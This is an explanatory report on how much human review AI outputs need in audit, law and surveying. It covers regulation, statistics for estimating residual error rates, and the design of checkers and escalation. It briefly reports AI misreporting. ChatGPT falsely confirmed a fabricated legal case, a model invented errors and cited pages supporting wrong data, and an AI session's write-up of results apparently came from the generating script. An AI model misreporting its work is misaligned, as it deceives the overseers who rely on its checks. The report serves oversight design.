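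In the guidance, *review* means that a person examines the final output. *Oversight* means that a person inspects intermediate outputs, authorises an action or chooses the next step while an agentic system is running. For the 1,000 contracts, reading the final payment terms is review, while examining the checker's objections before the reviser acts on them is oversight. Oversight can stop an error before later steps build on it, but its value depends on where the firm puts the control points, which the FRC again leaves to judgement.

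### Two examples with very different amounts of review

The guidance ends with two hypothetical tools. The first summarises a company's board minutes to help auditors identify risks. The auditor must still read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The firm in the example considers whether a more complex system could justify lighter review, but decides that current models may not be consistent enough.

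The second tool reads a client's contracts and scores each for the risk that the client has recorded revenue wrongly. Auditors then test the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody has to check each score, but staff consider whether the overall result fits what they know about the client, and the model refers a question to a person when its confidence is low.

The FRC says the lighter review is justified because the tool only chooses which contracts the auditors test, and other procedures may cover the same revenue. Since nobody checks each score, the firm relies heavily on its tests of the tool before release, which the FRC calls "a good proxy" for how the tool performs in use.

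This design has the same weakness as the gate in the contract example, because a risky contract that gets a low score never reaches an auditor. Referring contracts to a person doesn't solve the problem, since models can be confidently wrong. Under the guidance, auditors should watch for signs of trouble in the low-scoring contracts while they test the high-scoring ones, but they would learn more by also testing a small random sample of the low-scoring ones. The FRC says its examples may not show the best approach or include every mitigation a firm should use.

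### Can the same model review its own output?

The experiments support part of the FRC's view that a model can meaningfully review its own output if the second prompt gives it different priorities and objectives. But the tests of GPT-5 on its own code showed that where the work appears also matters, and the guidance doesn't mention starting a new conversation.

Different priorities help most when they direct the model to check something the first prompt left out, such as whether a later amendment changed the payment term. They can't give the model knowledge it lacks. Even in a fresh conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 missed most of the errors planted in its work.

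The guidance lists three things a firm can do with the review: use it to generate a better version, accept or reject the output, or refer the output to a person. It doesn't rank them, but referral is usually safer than rewriting when the producer is already accurate. The FRC also recommends reviews by different models, rule-based software and people, and doesn't present self-review as sufficient.

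### Criticism and the FRC's planned review

*How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), reports that practitioners found the guidance's three risk categories useful but saw gaps. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, was disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph". The term appears in several other places in the guidance, but its advice to reviewers is mostly to be aware of the bias, so Clark's criticism is reasonable. Awareness may not be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the AI's advice was flawed.

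Clark also wanted advice on what to ask software vendors. Ian Pay, who leads the institute's data analytics and technology work, said smaller firms lack the specialist teams the guidance assumes. McConnon has since accepted part of this criticism. According to DataSnipper, he said the FRC had aimed the guidance too narrowly at people who develop tools, when most firms buy them.

In July, the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) announced a review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI in audits. McConnon had said it would cover eight firms and take place later in 2026. The FRC plans to publish its observations and examples of good practice, which could show how firms decide how much human review to do. Ordinary inspections have revealed little so far. Inspectors saw only limited use of generative AI in the past year, and McConnon said inspections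 lag about a year behind practice.

An important question for the new review is whether firms measure how automated tools affect audit quality. The FRC's earlier review, *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025), examined how large firms approve these tools. According to the Financial Times, it found that the firms were not formally tracking the tools' effect on audit quality.

### Does the self-review threat apply to software?

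The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes a code of ethics that many national bodies adopt. The code defines a self-review threat as the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or earlier work when they rely on it for a current task. The judgement or work may be their own or that of someone else in their firm.

This definition covers accountants and other individuals in the firm. An AI model is neither, so a model that checks its own output does not create a self-review threat in the code's sense. The people who work with the model can, however. The *Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies draft statement to the accountancy profession* (2026), from five accountancy bodies in the UK and Ireland, gives the example of an accountant who helped design or implement an AI system and then uses it without independent oversight. On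 this reading, the threat applies directly to an employee who writes the checker's prompt and then decides whether the checker works.

A self-review threat can also arise when an audit firm gives a client its contract tool and the client uses the extracted terms in its accounts, because the firm would then be auditing figures that its own tool helped produce. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it* notes that IESBA's independence standards now address self-review threats from technology used to serve audit clients.

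The FRC issued separate guidance on 16 November 2026. *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) reports that it covers auditors who share insights from AI with the companies they audit, or who give those companies access to the technology. The guidance lists self-review as one of four threats. Like the March guidance, it adds no new requirements, and auditors may often not need a formal assessment for insights that come from work done to support the audit opinion.

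The self-review threat is still a useful analogy for a model that checks itself. The code addresses the risk that people judge their own work poorly, and self-attribution bias has a similar effect in models. But the remedies differ, because an accountant can ask a colleague who had no part in the work to review it, while a second model, even one from another company, may share many of the first one's mistakes.

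Other parts of the code apply to the accountant who relies on the checker, whatever the status of the software. Chartered Accountants Worldwide notes that the code names automation bias as a threat to objectivity. According to ICAS's *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI*, accountants must also consider what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude. Such a person might well object if a firm called a check independent when the same model had produced the work and checked it. If accountants can't reduce a threat to an acceptable level, they may have to decline the work.

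### Audit supervision in the US and internationally

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard AS 1201 makes the engagement partner responsible for supervising audits of US-listed companies. Supervisors must review whether team members did the work, whether it met its objectives and whether the results support the conclusions. The amount of supervision depends on the type of work, the risk of a material misstatement, and each team member's knowledge, skill and ability.

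The standard applies awkwardly to AI because a model isn't a team member. A firm can judge an auditor's ability partly from years of experience, but it can only learn a model's ability by testing it on the task. But the person who uses the model is a team member, so the supervisor has to evaluate that person's decision to rely on it.

In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs issued a practice aid on AI in audits. In *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, Bacudo (2026) reports that one part covers companies' use of AI in financial reporting and the other covers auditors' own use. It warns that AI can distort evidence and judgements unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and professional scepticism.

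The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has also chosen voluntary guidance, which it says lets it move faster and adapt as the technology changes (IAASB, 2026). *IAASB issues initial guidance on AI tools in audit quality management* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the first of four guides on managing the quality of AI tools came out in November. This approach avoids setting rules that soon become outdated, but it gives inspectors no new minimum to enforce.

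### Lawyers' duties and false citations

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. These duties include competence, confidentiality, honesty toward courts, and supervising other lawyers and nonlawyer assistance. The opinion is advisory because the states set the binding rules.

Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In one example, which closely resembles the case of the 1,000 contracts, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set by hand and found the summaries accurate.

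This rule is practical, but it doesn't specify how large the smaller set must be. In the contract example, 20 of the 951 released terms were wrong, so a lawyer who checked 50 terms at random would have about a one in three chance of finding no errors.

Courts are much stricter about citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023), a lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real, and ChatGPT wrongly said it was. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyer's question was in effect a self-check in the same conversation, the weakest of the four arrangements.

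American courts have also sanctioned lawyers who did not use the AI themselves. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case over invented citations. One had used ChatGPT to add the citations, and the other two had put their names to the filings without checking them.

The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which the High Court decided in June 2025 together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In *Ayinde*, a barrister cited five cases that did not exist. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor relied on legal research by the client, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

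The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check it against authoritative sources before using it in their work. The same duty applies when they rely on someone else's AI research, just as it does when they rely on a trainee's work. Possible sanctions include public criticism, costs orders, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the most serious cases, referral to the police.

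The court also told the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers that guidance alone was not enough. It called on them to take practical and effective measures, and warned that judges at future hearings would ask whether they had met their responsibilities. A firm that sets up a workflow with no real citation check may therefore have to explain that decision, as well as the conduct of the lawyer who signed the filing. Later in 2025, in *MS (Bangladesh)*, the Upper Tribunal followed *Ayinde* and referred a barrister to the regulator for citing a nonexistent case.

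A strict rule is reasonable here because a citation check is quick and has a definite answer. These decisions give much less guidance on how to review an AI tool's judgement on questions such as whether a clause is unusually risky.

### Surveyors

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has gone further than most professional bodies by making rules on AI mandatory for its members and regulated firms. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, took effect on 9 March 2026 and covers AI whose outputs materially affect a surveying service. Firms must assess whether AI suits the task, keep a register of its risks, and tell clients in writing before using it.

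The standard requires a qualified surveyor to decide whether an output is reliable enough to use, and to record the reasons. Where a system produces too many outputs to assess individually, it provides for regular random samples. This suits a self-auditing workflow better than a general duty to review, because a random sample can include outputs that the checker passed. As with the bar association's example, firms still have to decide the sample size.

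### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

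Most tools in accounting and law fall outside these rules. CCAB expects most accounting and audit software to count as "limited risk", which mainly brings transparency duties. AI for recruitment or credit scoring is high-risk. The high-risk list also includes tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law, and similar tools for arbitrators, but not a lawyer's own research tool. A consulting firm that screens job applicants for a client would need to take Article 14 seriously, but a firm that extracts payment terms from business contracts probably would not.

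Some systems used in the listed areas are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already completed. The exemption could cover a tool that polishes a recruiter's finished notes. But a workflow that evaluates applicants by profiling them always counts as high-risk, even if a second model checks the results.

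These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Part of Ben Green's objection to human oversight rules applies to Article 14, because a person who can override a system won't necessarily notice when to do so. But the word "effectively" gives regulators a basis for asking whether oversight works in practice. A provider could offer a stop button and a warning about automation bias and still not meet the requirement if reviewers had no realistic way to identify errors.

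### How much human review is enough?

All of the rules make a person or firm responsible for the result, and most require more checking when the risk is higher. An AI checker's approval does not replace professional responsibility under any of them. The rules differ in how much of the work a person must examine.

| Source | Status | What people must examine |
|---|---|---|
| FRC guidance | Voluntary | Depends on the use, the testing and the other safeguards |
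| CCAB draft statement | Draft for consultation | AI output in general, checked against authoritative sources |
| AS 1201 | Binding for audits of US-listed companies | Depends on the work, the risk and the team's ability |
| Formal Opinion 512 | Advisory | Depends on the tool and the task, and testing a smaller set can be enough |
| *Ayinde* | Binding court decision | AI legal research, before a lawyer relies on it |
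| RICS standard | Mandatory for members and regulated firms | Individual outputs, or random samples when there are too many |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest | Enough for effective oversight, in proportion to the risk |

These answers can conflict. CCAB tells accountants to "never take an AI output at face value" and to always verify its accuracy. Taken literally, that would rule out the FRC's contract example, in which nobody checks each score. A sensible reading is that a firm can verify a tool's output by testing samples of it, but the final statement should make this clear.

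The rules also do not define what should count as evidence of adequate review. The FRC lets strong test results justify lighter review, but it sets no detection rate for the checker and no limit on the errors that may remain. The rules do not specify how long a reviewer should have for each file either, although a competent person with two minutes may catch fewer errors than a junior with twenty.

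IESBA (2026) lists six questions that it "cannot answer alone", including what counts as a sufficient understanding of AI and whether that depends on how heavily the accountant relies on AI. According to DataSnipper, McConnon expects that the level of human review could look very different within a few years. For now, a firm has to set its own level of review and be ready to defend it, which will be difficult if it doesn't know how many errors its workflow and its reviewers let through.

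## How to measure the errors that the workflow lets through

The residual error rate is the share of released outputs that are still wrong. A firm can't learn this rate from the workflow's own verdicts, because the checker has judged every released output to be correct. Someone has to establish the right answer for at least some of those outputs in another way.

### Why the pass rate doesn't measure quality

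Suppose the checker flags 58 of the 1,000 contracts and passes the other 942, a pass rate of 94.2%. Very different situations produce that figure:

| Wrong terms before the check | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged | Wrong terms among the 942 passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 100% | 0% | 58 | 0 |
| 50 | 40% | 4% | 58 | 30 (3.2%) |
| 100 | 40% | 2% | 58 | 60 (6.4%) |

If an update made the producer less accurate and the checker less prone to false alarms, the firm could move from the middle row to the bottom one, where it would release twice as many errors with the same pass rate. The examples below use the middle row, in which the checker flags 20 of the 50 wrong terms and 38 of the 950 right ones.

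Agreement with people can also mislead, because a high rate doesn't show how many errors a checker catches. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. But a checker that passed every contract would be right on 95% of them without catching any errors.

### Correcting for an imperfect checker

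If a firm knows how often its checker errs, it can work backwards from the flagged share to the true error rate. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. The flagged share f consists of wrong outputs that the checker catches and right outputs that it flags by mistake:

f = de + a(1 − e)

Solving for e gives

e = (f − a) / (d − a)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the correction fails when d equals a, because the test then flags healthy and sick people equally often and its results carry no information about how common the disease is.

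For the contracts, the error rate before checking is e = (0.058 − 0.04) / (0.40 − 0.04) = 5%. The checker misses 60% of those errors, so the residual error rate is 0.05 × 0.60 / 0.942 = 3.2%.

Now suppose the firm believes that the detection rate is 70%, because the checker caught 70% of the errors in tests on other people's work. The formula then gives an error rate of 0.018 / 0.66 = 2.7% and a residual error rate of 0.9%, less than a third of the true figure. The checker's output would not reveal the mistake, since both detection rates are consistent with 58 flags. Reviewing the flagged contracts wouldn't reveal it either, because the firm would find that 20 were wrong, divide by 0.7 and conclude that the checker had missed about nine errors instead of 30.

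The correction therefore needs unbiased estimates of the checker's accuracy for the particular application, a condition that *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* states for medical tests. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens without them. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. The difference d − a was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but when Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind (95% confidence interval 19 to 49).

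Even good estimates of d and a may be too imprecise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that allows for this. It rests on the approximate variance

Var(e) = [f(1 − f)/n + e²d(1 − d)/m₀ + (1 − e)²a(1 − a)/m₁] / (d − a)²

where n is the number of outputs the checker judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right outputs that people labelled to estimate d and a. With 1,000 contracts and 100 labels of each kind, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 5% the firm is trying to estimate. Most of that comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. If people instead spent the 200 labels on a random sample of the contracts and counted the errors, the standard error would be 1.5 points.

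### Sampling what the workflow has passed

The most direct way to estimate the residual error rate is to have people review a random sample of passed outputs. This works however accurate the checker is. Mixing in some flagged outputs, without labeling them, keeps reviewers from assuming that every item has already passed.

A sample with no errors doesn't mean that there are none. If a share r of the passed outputs is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random ones is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

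(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, which gives r ≈ 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this approximation, called the rule of three, when a drug trial with a sample of more than 30 finds no cases of a side effect. If reviewers find no errors in 300 contracts, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

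| Contracts reviewed, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of this result if 30 of the 942 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 37% |
| 47 | 6.2% | 21% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | less than 0.01% |

A firm that reviews 5% of its passed contracts would read 47 of them. It would have about a one in five chance of finding no errors, and might then report that its sample was clean. The number of contracts in the sample matters much more than the percentage.

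When reviewers do find errors, the firm can estimate the error rate. Ten errors in 300 contracts would suggest a residual error rate of 3.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8% to 6.0%. If people have also reviewed all 58 flagged contracts and found 20 errors, the estimated total is 20 + 942 × 10/300, or about 51 wrong terms, close to the true 50.

The rule of three assumes that reviewers draw each contract independently. It may be easier to pick 30 clients and read ten contracts from each, but a client's contracts often share a template and therefore an error. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* dealt with a similar problem, because each child received several treatments. With no adverse events, the researchers couldn't estimate how strongly a child's results were correlated, so they calculated the bound for correlations of 0, 0.5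 and 1. With a correlation of 0.5 within clients, the 300 contracts would carry as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound would be about 5.5% instead of 1%.

Each group of people also needs its own sample. In the earlier example of 800 files from group A and 200 from group B, a random sample of 300 would include only about 60 from group B. If none of those had an error, group B's error rate could still be about 5%. Reviewers need to read a larger share of the files from small groups. To be 95% confident that fewer than two of group B's 200 files are wrong, they would have to read 155 and find no errors.

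### How much human labelling can a model replace?

A firm can label a few outputs by hand and have a strong model judge the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision, no matter how many verdicts the firm collects.

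The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the truth (right or wrong) and the verdict (pass or flag). With unlimited machine verdicts, the best unbiased estimate needs 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as an estimate from human labels alone. For a checker that flags wrong outputs more often than right ones,

ρ² = (d − a) × (w_f − w_p)

where w_f is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong and w_p is the share of passed outputs that are wrong. "No more accurate" means that the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's outputs are. This is the same as saying that the judge raises at least as many false alarms as it catches errors. In that case w_f is at most one half, so ρ² is too.

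In the contract example, the checker is right on 932 contracts and the producer on 950, so the limit applies. The checker would save the firm about 11% of its human labels, much less than half, because ρ² = 0.36 × (0.345 − 0.032) = 0.11. The better checker from the start of the report, which caught 60% of errors and had a 2% false-alarm rate, was right on 961 contracts, so the limit doesn't apply to it. It would still save only 34% of the labels.

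The proof assumes that scores and verdicts are yes or no, that people label a random sample and that the estimate is unbiased. A firm could avoid the last condition by trusting an old detection rate, but Fiedler's biology test shows that this is dangerous. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for one common method when the judge gives graded scores. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the saving rises from a half to three-quarters. Larger savings are therefore possible when checking is much easier than doing the task.

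In their experiments with yes-or-no verdicts on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the saving stayed below half except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With graded scores on the multiple-choice questions, the saving was also slightly above half when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, which was only about 5% less accurate. Those models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a firm uses.

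### Newer ways to combine human and machine verdicts

Prediction-powered inference estimates the error rate without estimating the detection rate. It starts with the share of all outputs that the checker flagged, then adjusts it by the average gap between human and machine verdicts in a random sample. Suppose people review 300 of the 1,000 contracts and find that 15 are wrong (5%), while the checker flagged 18 of the same 300 (6%). The checker overstated the error rate by one percentage point in the sample, so the firm subtracts one point from the 5.8% flagged across all the contracts and estimates 4.8%.

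Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the machine's verdicts less weight when they are less informative, so a poor checker does little harm. But Lee and colleagues showed that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if errors are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the work being measured, while the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased as long as d and a stay the same. A firm can avoid this problem by labelling a fresh random sample of its current work.

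Recent tests suggest that the Rogan–Gladen correction seldom saves human effort. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on comparisons of chatbot answers, and none gave a more precise result than using the same human labels for direct evaluation. GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise result on an easier set of comparisons. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as judges of one another's answers, which made 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Only six pairs needed fewer human labels than direct sampling on text questions, and none did on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly but would have needed four times as many human labels as direct sampling. By the same formula, the contract checker would need about seven times as many.

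A model's confidence can still help a firm decide which outputs to sample. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by stated confidence, drew a random sample from each group and weighted the results by group size. This gives a valid estimate even if the model is overconfident. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got proportionally larger samples, and about 2.8 for a simple random sample. The error rose to 4.6 points when every group got the same number of labels, so a poor allocation can make the estimate less accurate than one from a simple random sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another approach, which builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between parts of the data.

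### Planted errors

In a planted-error test, a firm inserts known mistakes into its work and counts how many the checker flags. Many airports test security staff this way. Software adds stored images of weapons or bombs to X-rays of real bags, because real threats are too rare to show how well someone detects them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require such systems, but that the added images sometimes look unrealistic.

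Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A firm testing a contract workflow should therefore remove an amendment from some files as well as change numbers in others.

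A test also needs clean files, or a checker that flags everything will get a perfect score. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) included an unaltered copy of each paper. It used three levels of severity, from subtle to blatant, and put only four errors in each altered copy so that errors were realistically rare.

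The share of errors caught depends heavily on the kind of error. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026) found only 27% of 115 planted logical errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), a model checking data from documents caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed every entry in two swapped columns and cited page numbers to support the wrong entries.

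The amount of work in each request also affects how many errors a model catches. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro caught 50% of planted errors when it checked one document at a time, but 2.8% when it checked a large batch. It also reported errors in the large batch that weren't in any document. A firm should run its test with the same prompt and batch size that it uses for client work.

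The main weakness of planted errors is that real ones may be harder to spot. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) warns that errors written by a language model may have unnatural wording that makes them easy to detect. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to recognise planted errors, then tested them on real model mistakes. Recognition fell from 94% to 8% for Qwen2.5 on Sudoku and from 83% to 20% for Gemma 3 on multiplication, even though the method for planting multiplication errors could reproduce 99% of Gemma's real ones exactly. These models had been trained on planted errors, so the drop may be smaller for a checker that works from a prompt. Still, a similar gap could lead a firm to measure a 70% detection rate when the true rate is 40%.

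Realistic planted errors may be easier to create for structured data. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) found that error-detection programs scored about the same on generated and real errors in data tables. This result is encouraging for ledgers but less relevant to legal memos.

### Tests on live output and before-and-after logs

A firm can measure what share of real errors the checker catches by having people establish the right answer for a random sample of the producer's output, then looking up which errors the checker flagged. This takes a lot of reading when errors are rare. With a 5% error rate, people would have to read about 1,000 contracts to collect 50 errors. If the checker had flagged 20 of them, the detection rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

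Errors that clients or partners have reported take no extra work to find and are good additions to a test set. But they don't give an unbiased detection rate, because people report the errors they notice, which may also be the ones a checker finds easily.

For each output, the firm also needs to save the producer's first version, the checker's verdict, the reviser's version and the gate's decision. Without the first version, the firm can't calculate the correction and corruption rates. The log should also record the model, the prompt and the date.

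### When experts disagree about the right answer

All of these methods treat a person's answer as the truth, but people make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer reads all 942 passed contracts, catches 80% of the 30 wrong terms and wrongly rejects 2% of the 912 right ones. The reviewer would report about 42 errors, a rate of 4.5% instead of 3.2%. When errors are rare, even a reviewer's small false-alarm rate can distort the result.

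For questions with a definite answer, a second reviewer can remove many of these mistakes. In the data used in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), at least two people labelled each answer and another person settled disagreements. The reviewers should work separately, so one person's answer doesn't influence the other's.

Some questions have no settled answer, such as whether a clause is unusually risky. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to evaluate models on executive decisions, acknowledges that another group of experts would have produced different numbers. For such questions, a firm can report the error rate as a range. If reviewers agree that six of 300 passed memos are wrong and disagree about another nine, the error rate in the sample is between 2% and 5%. Collecting more memos would make both figures more precise but wouldn't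 close the gap between them.

### Retesting after a model update

A measured error rate applies only to the combination of producer, checker, prompts and type of work it was measured on. A firm that reviews 25 contracts a week from those that the checker passed would reach 300 in 12 weeks, but if the model changes in week eight, only the reviews from the last few weeks apply to the current workflow.

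The firm may not know that a model has changed. Litvak notes that providers update some models without changing their names, and that the two commercial review tools in the test gave no version number. The firm can ask its vendor for a fixed version and for notice of changes. It can also run the same small set of test files every week, since a sudden change in the verdicts would suggest an update.

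A newer model isn't always a better checker. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors and the older Opus 4.6 caught 59. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to assume an improvement.

The amount of new human work a retest needs depends on what changed. As Fiedler points out, a new judge can run on outputs that people have already labelled, so a firm that replaces only its checker can compare the old and new ones on its existing log of known errors. If they disagree on 12 errors and the new checker misses ten of those, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time.

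If the producer changes, the old labels are much less useful, because the new producer will make different mistakes and the checker may be better or worse at catching them. People then need to label a sample of the new producer's output.

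## How a firm can divide checking between machines and people

Once a firm knows how often its workflow makes mistakes, it can decide which checks to assign to software, to a model and to a person. The arrangement below has seven parts. The evidence for them comes from separate experiments and professional advice, not from a trial of the whole arrangement in a working firm.

| Part | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
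|---|---|---|
| External checks, before any model's verdict | The producer and the checker share a misreading | Connecting the workflow to reliable records |
| A checker in a fresh conversation, with its own access to the sources | Leniency toward the model's own work, and errors copied from the producer's summary | A second pass over the documents |
| A limit on revision rounds | Revisions that spoil correct work | Some fixable errors go to a person |
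| Control points before irreversible steps | Mistakes that nobody can undo | Delay |
| Escalation by consequence as well as confidence | Confident mistakes on important items | More items for people to read |
| A named person with the time and authority to stop the work | Approval without real review | Reviewer hours and some missed deadlines |
| Logs that the workflow cannot edit | Records of checks that never ran | Storage and protection of client data |

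External checks come first because they have the best evidence and use little human time. In the contract example, 30 wrong payment terms get past the checker. Suppose comparing the terms with invoice due dates flags 15 of these errors and 10 correct terms. A person who spends 20 minutes on each of the 25 flagged contracts would find the 15 errors in just over eight hours.

A model is less lenient when it reviews its own work in a fresh conversation, but it still misses many problems. In Song's experiment, such a review found 48% of the planted factual errors, but only 19% of the omissions and 13% of the places where the work didn't suit its intended setting. That reviewer saw only the work itself. A contract checker should also be able to open the contract and its amendments.

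Firms have reason to limit revision because models reject a lot of good work. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that a model reviewing its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family. The damage was small only because the model left 15 of the 18 wrongly rejected answers unchanged. It changed the other three, and all three became wrong. More rounds may add to the problem. Song cites an earlier experiment in which repeated review raised false alarms by 62% without finding more errors. Where no external check exists, one round is a reasonable limit, after which a disputed item goes to a person.

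The case for control points rests more on common sense than on experiments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval before an agent sends emails, deletes files or buys anything. For the contract tool, the control point belongs just before payment reminders go out.

There is also little direct evidence that naming a responsible person improves review. But a reviewer who finds a serious problem the day before a deadline can't do much about it without the authority to delay the work. The firm should name that person on the file and schedule the hours they need.

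Song excluded one run because its records couldn't be verified. An AI session had written up the results, and 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. Ordinary software should therefore record each step in a file that the workflow can't change. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) also recommends recording people's approvals, rejections and reasons, which would reveal a reviewer who never rejects anything.

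### Choosing what to escalate

Sending an item to a person is worthwhile when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of a review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best threshold from this. If c_r is the cost of a review, c_e is the cost of an error and p is the probability that the output is right, the gate should escalate when

p < 1 − c_r / c_e

The threshold is 95% if a wrong payment term costs as much as 20 reviews, and 99% if it costs as much as 100. The formula applies only if the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a version for a fallible reviewer that replaces the 1 with q, the reviewer's probability of being right. If q is 97%, the first threshold falls from 95% to 92%, because review is less useful when the reviewer is less reliable.

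Some items should therefore go to a person however confident the model is, because the consequences of a mistake matter as much as the model's confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule that sends an action to a person when confidence is below a limit, when the action is irreversible or when its cost is above a set amount. For the contracts, a firm could have a person check those of every client above a certain annual billing. This would catch some of the mistakes that the model makes with high confidence and that a confidence threshold would let through.

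Software should apply the rule, because models differ greatly in when they ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models a prediction task and told them how accurate their predictions were likely to be. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to escalate at an accuracy of about 53%, but GPT-5-nano did so only at 91%. When they weren't told, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a review, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%, which still left about one in eight wrong.

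In an audit, a firm that escalates less when its reviewers are busy would let more errors through in the busiest weeks of the year. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) mentions that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight, which may be fine for booking questions.

### How to calibrate the threshold

A model that reports 95% confidence isn't necessarily right 95% of the time, so the firm has to find out which threshold delivers the error rate it wants. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method for AI judges that choose the better of two texts. Applied to payment terms, it works like this:

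1. People establish the right answer for a random set of contracts. Jung and colleagues used about 500 cases.
2. The model gives its answer and a confidence score for each contract.
3. The firm chooses the highest error rate it will accept, α, and the risk it will take that the calibration fails, δ.
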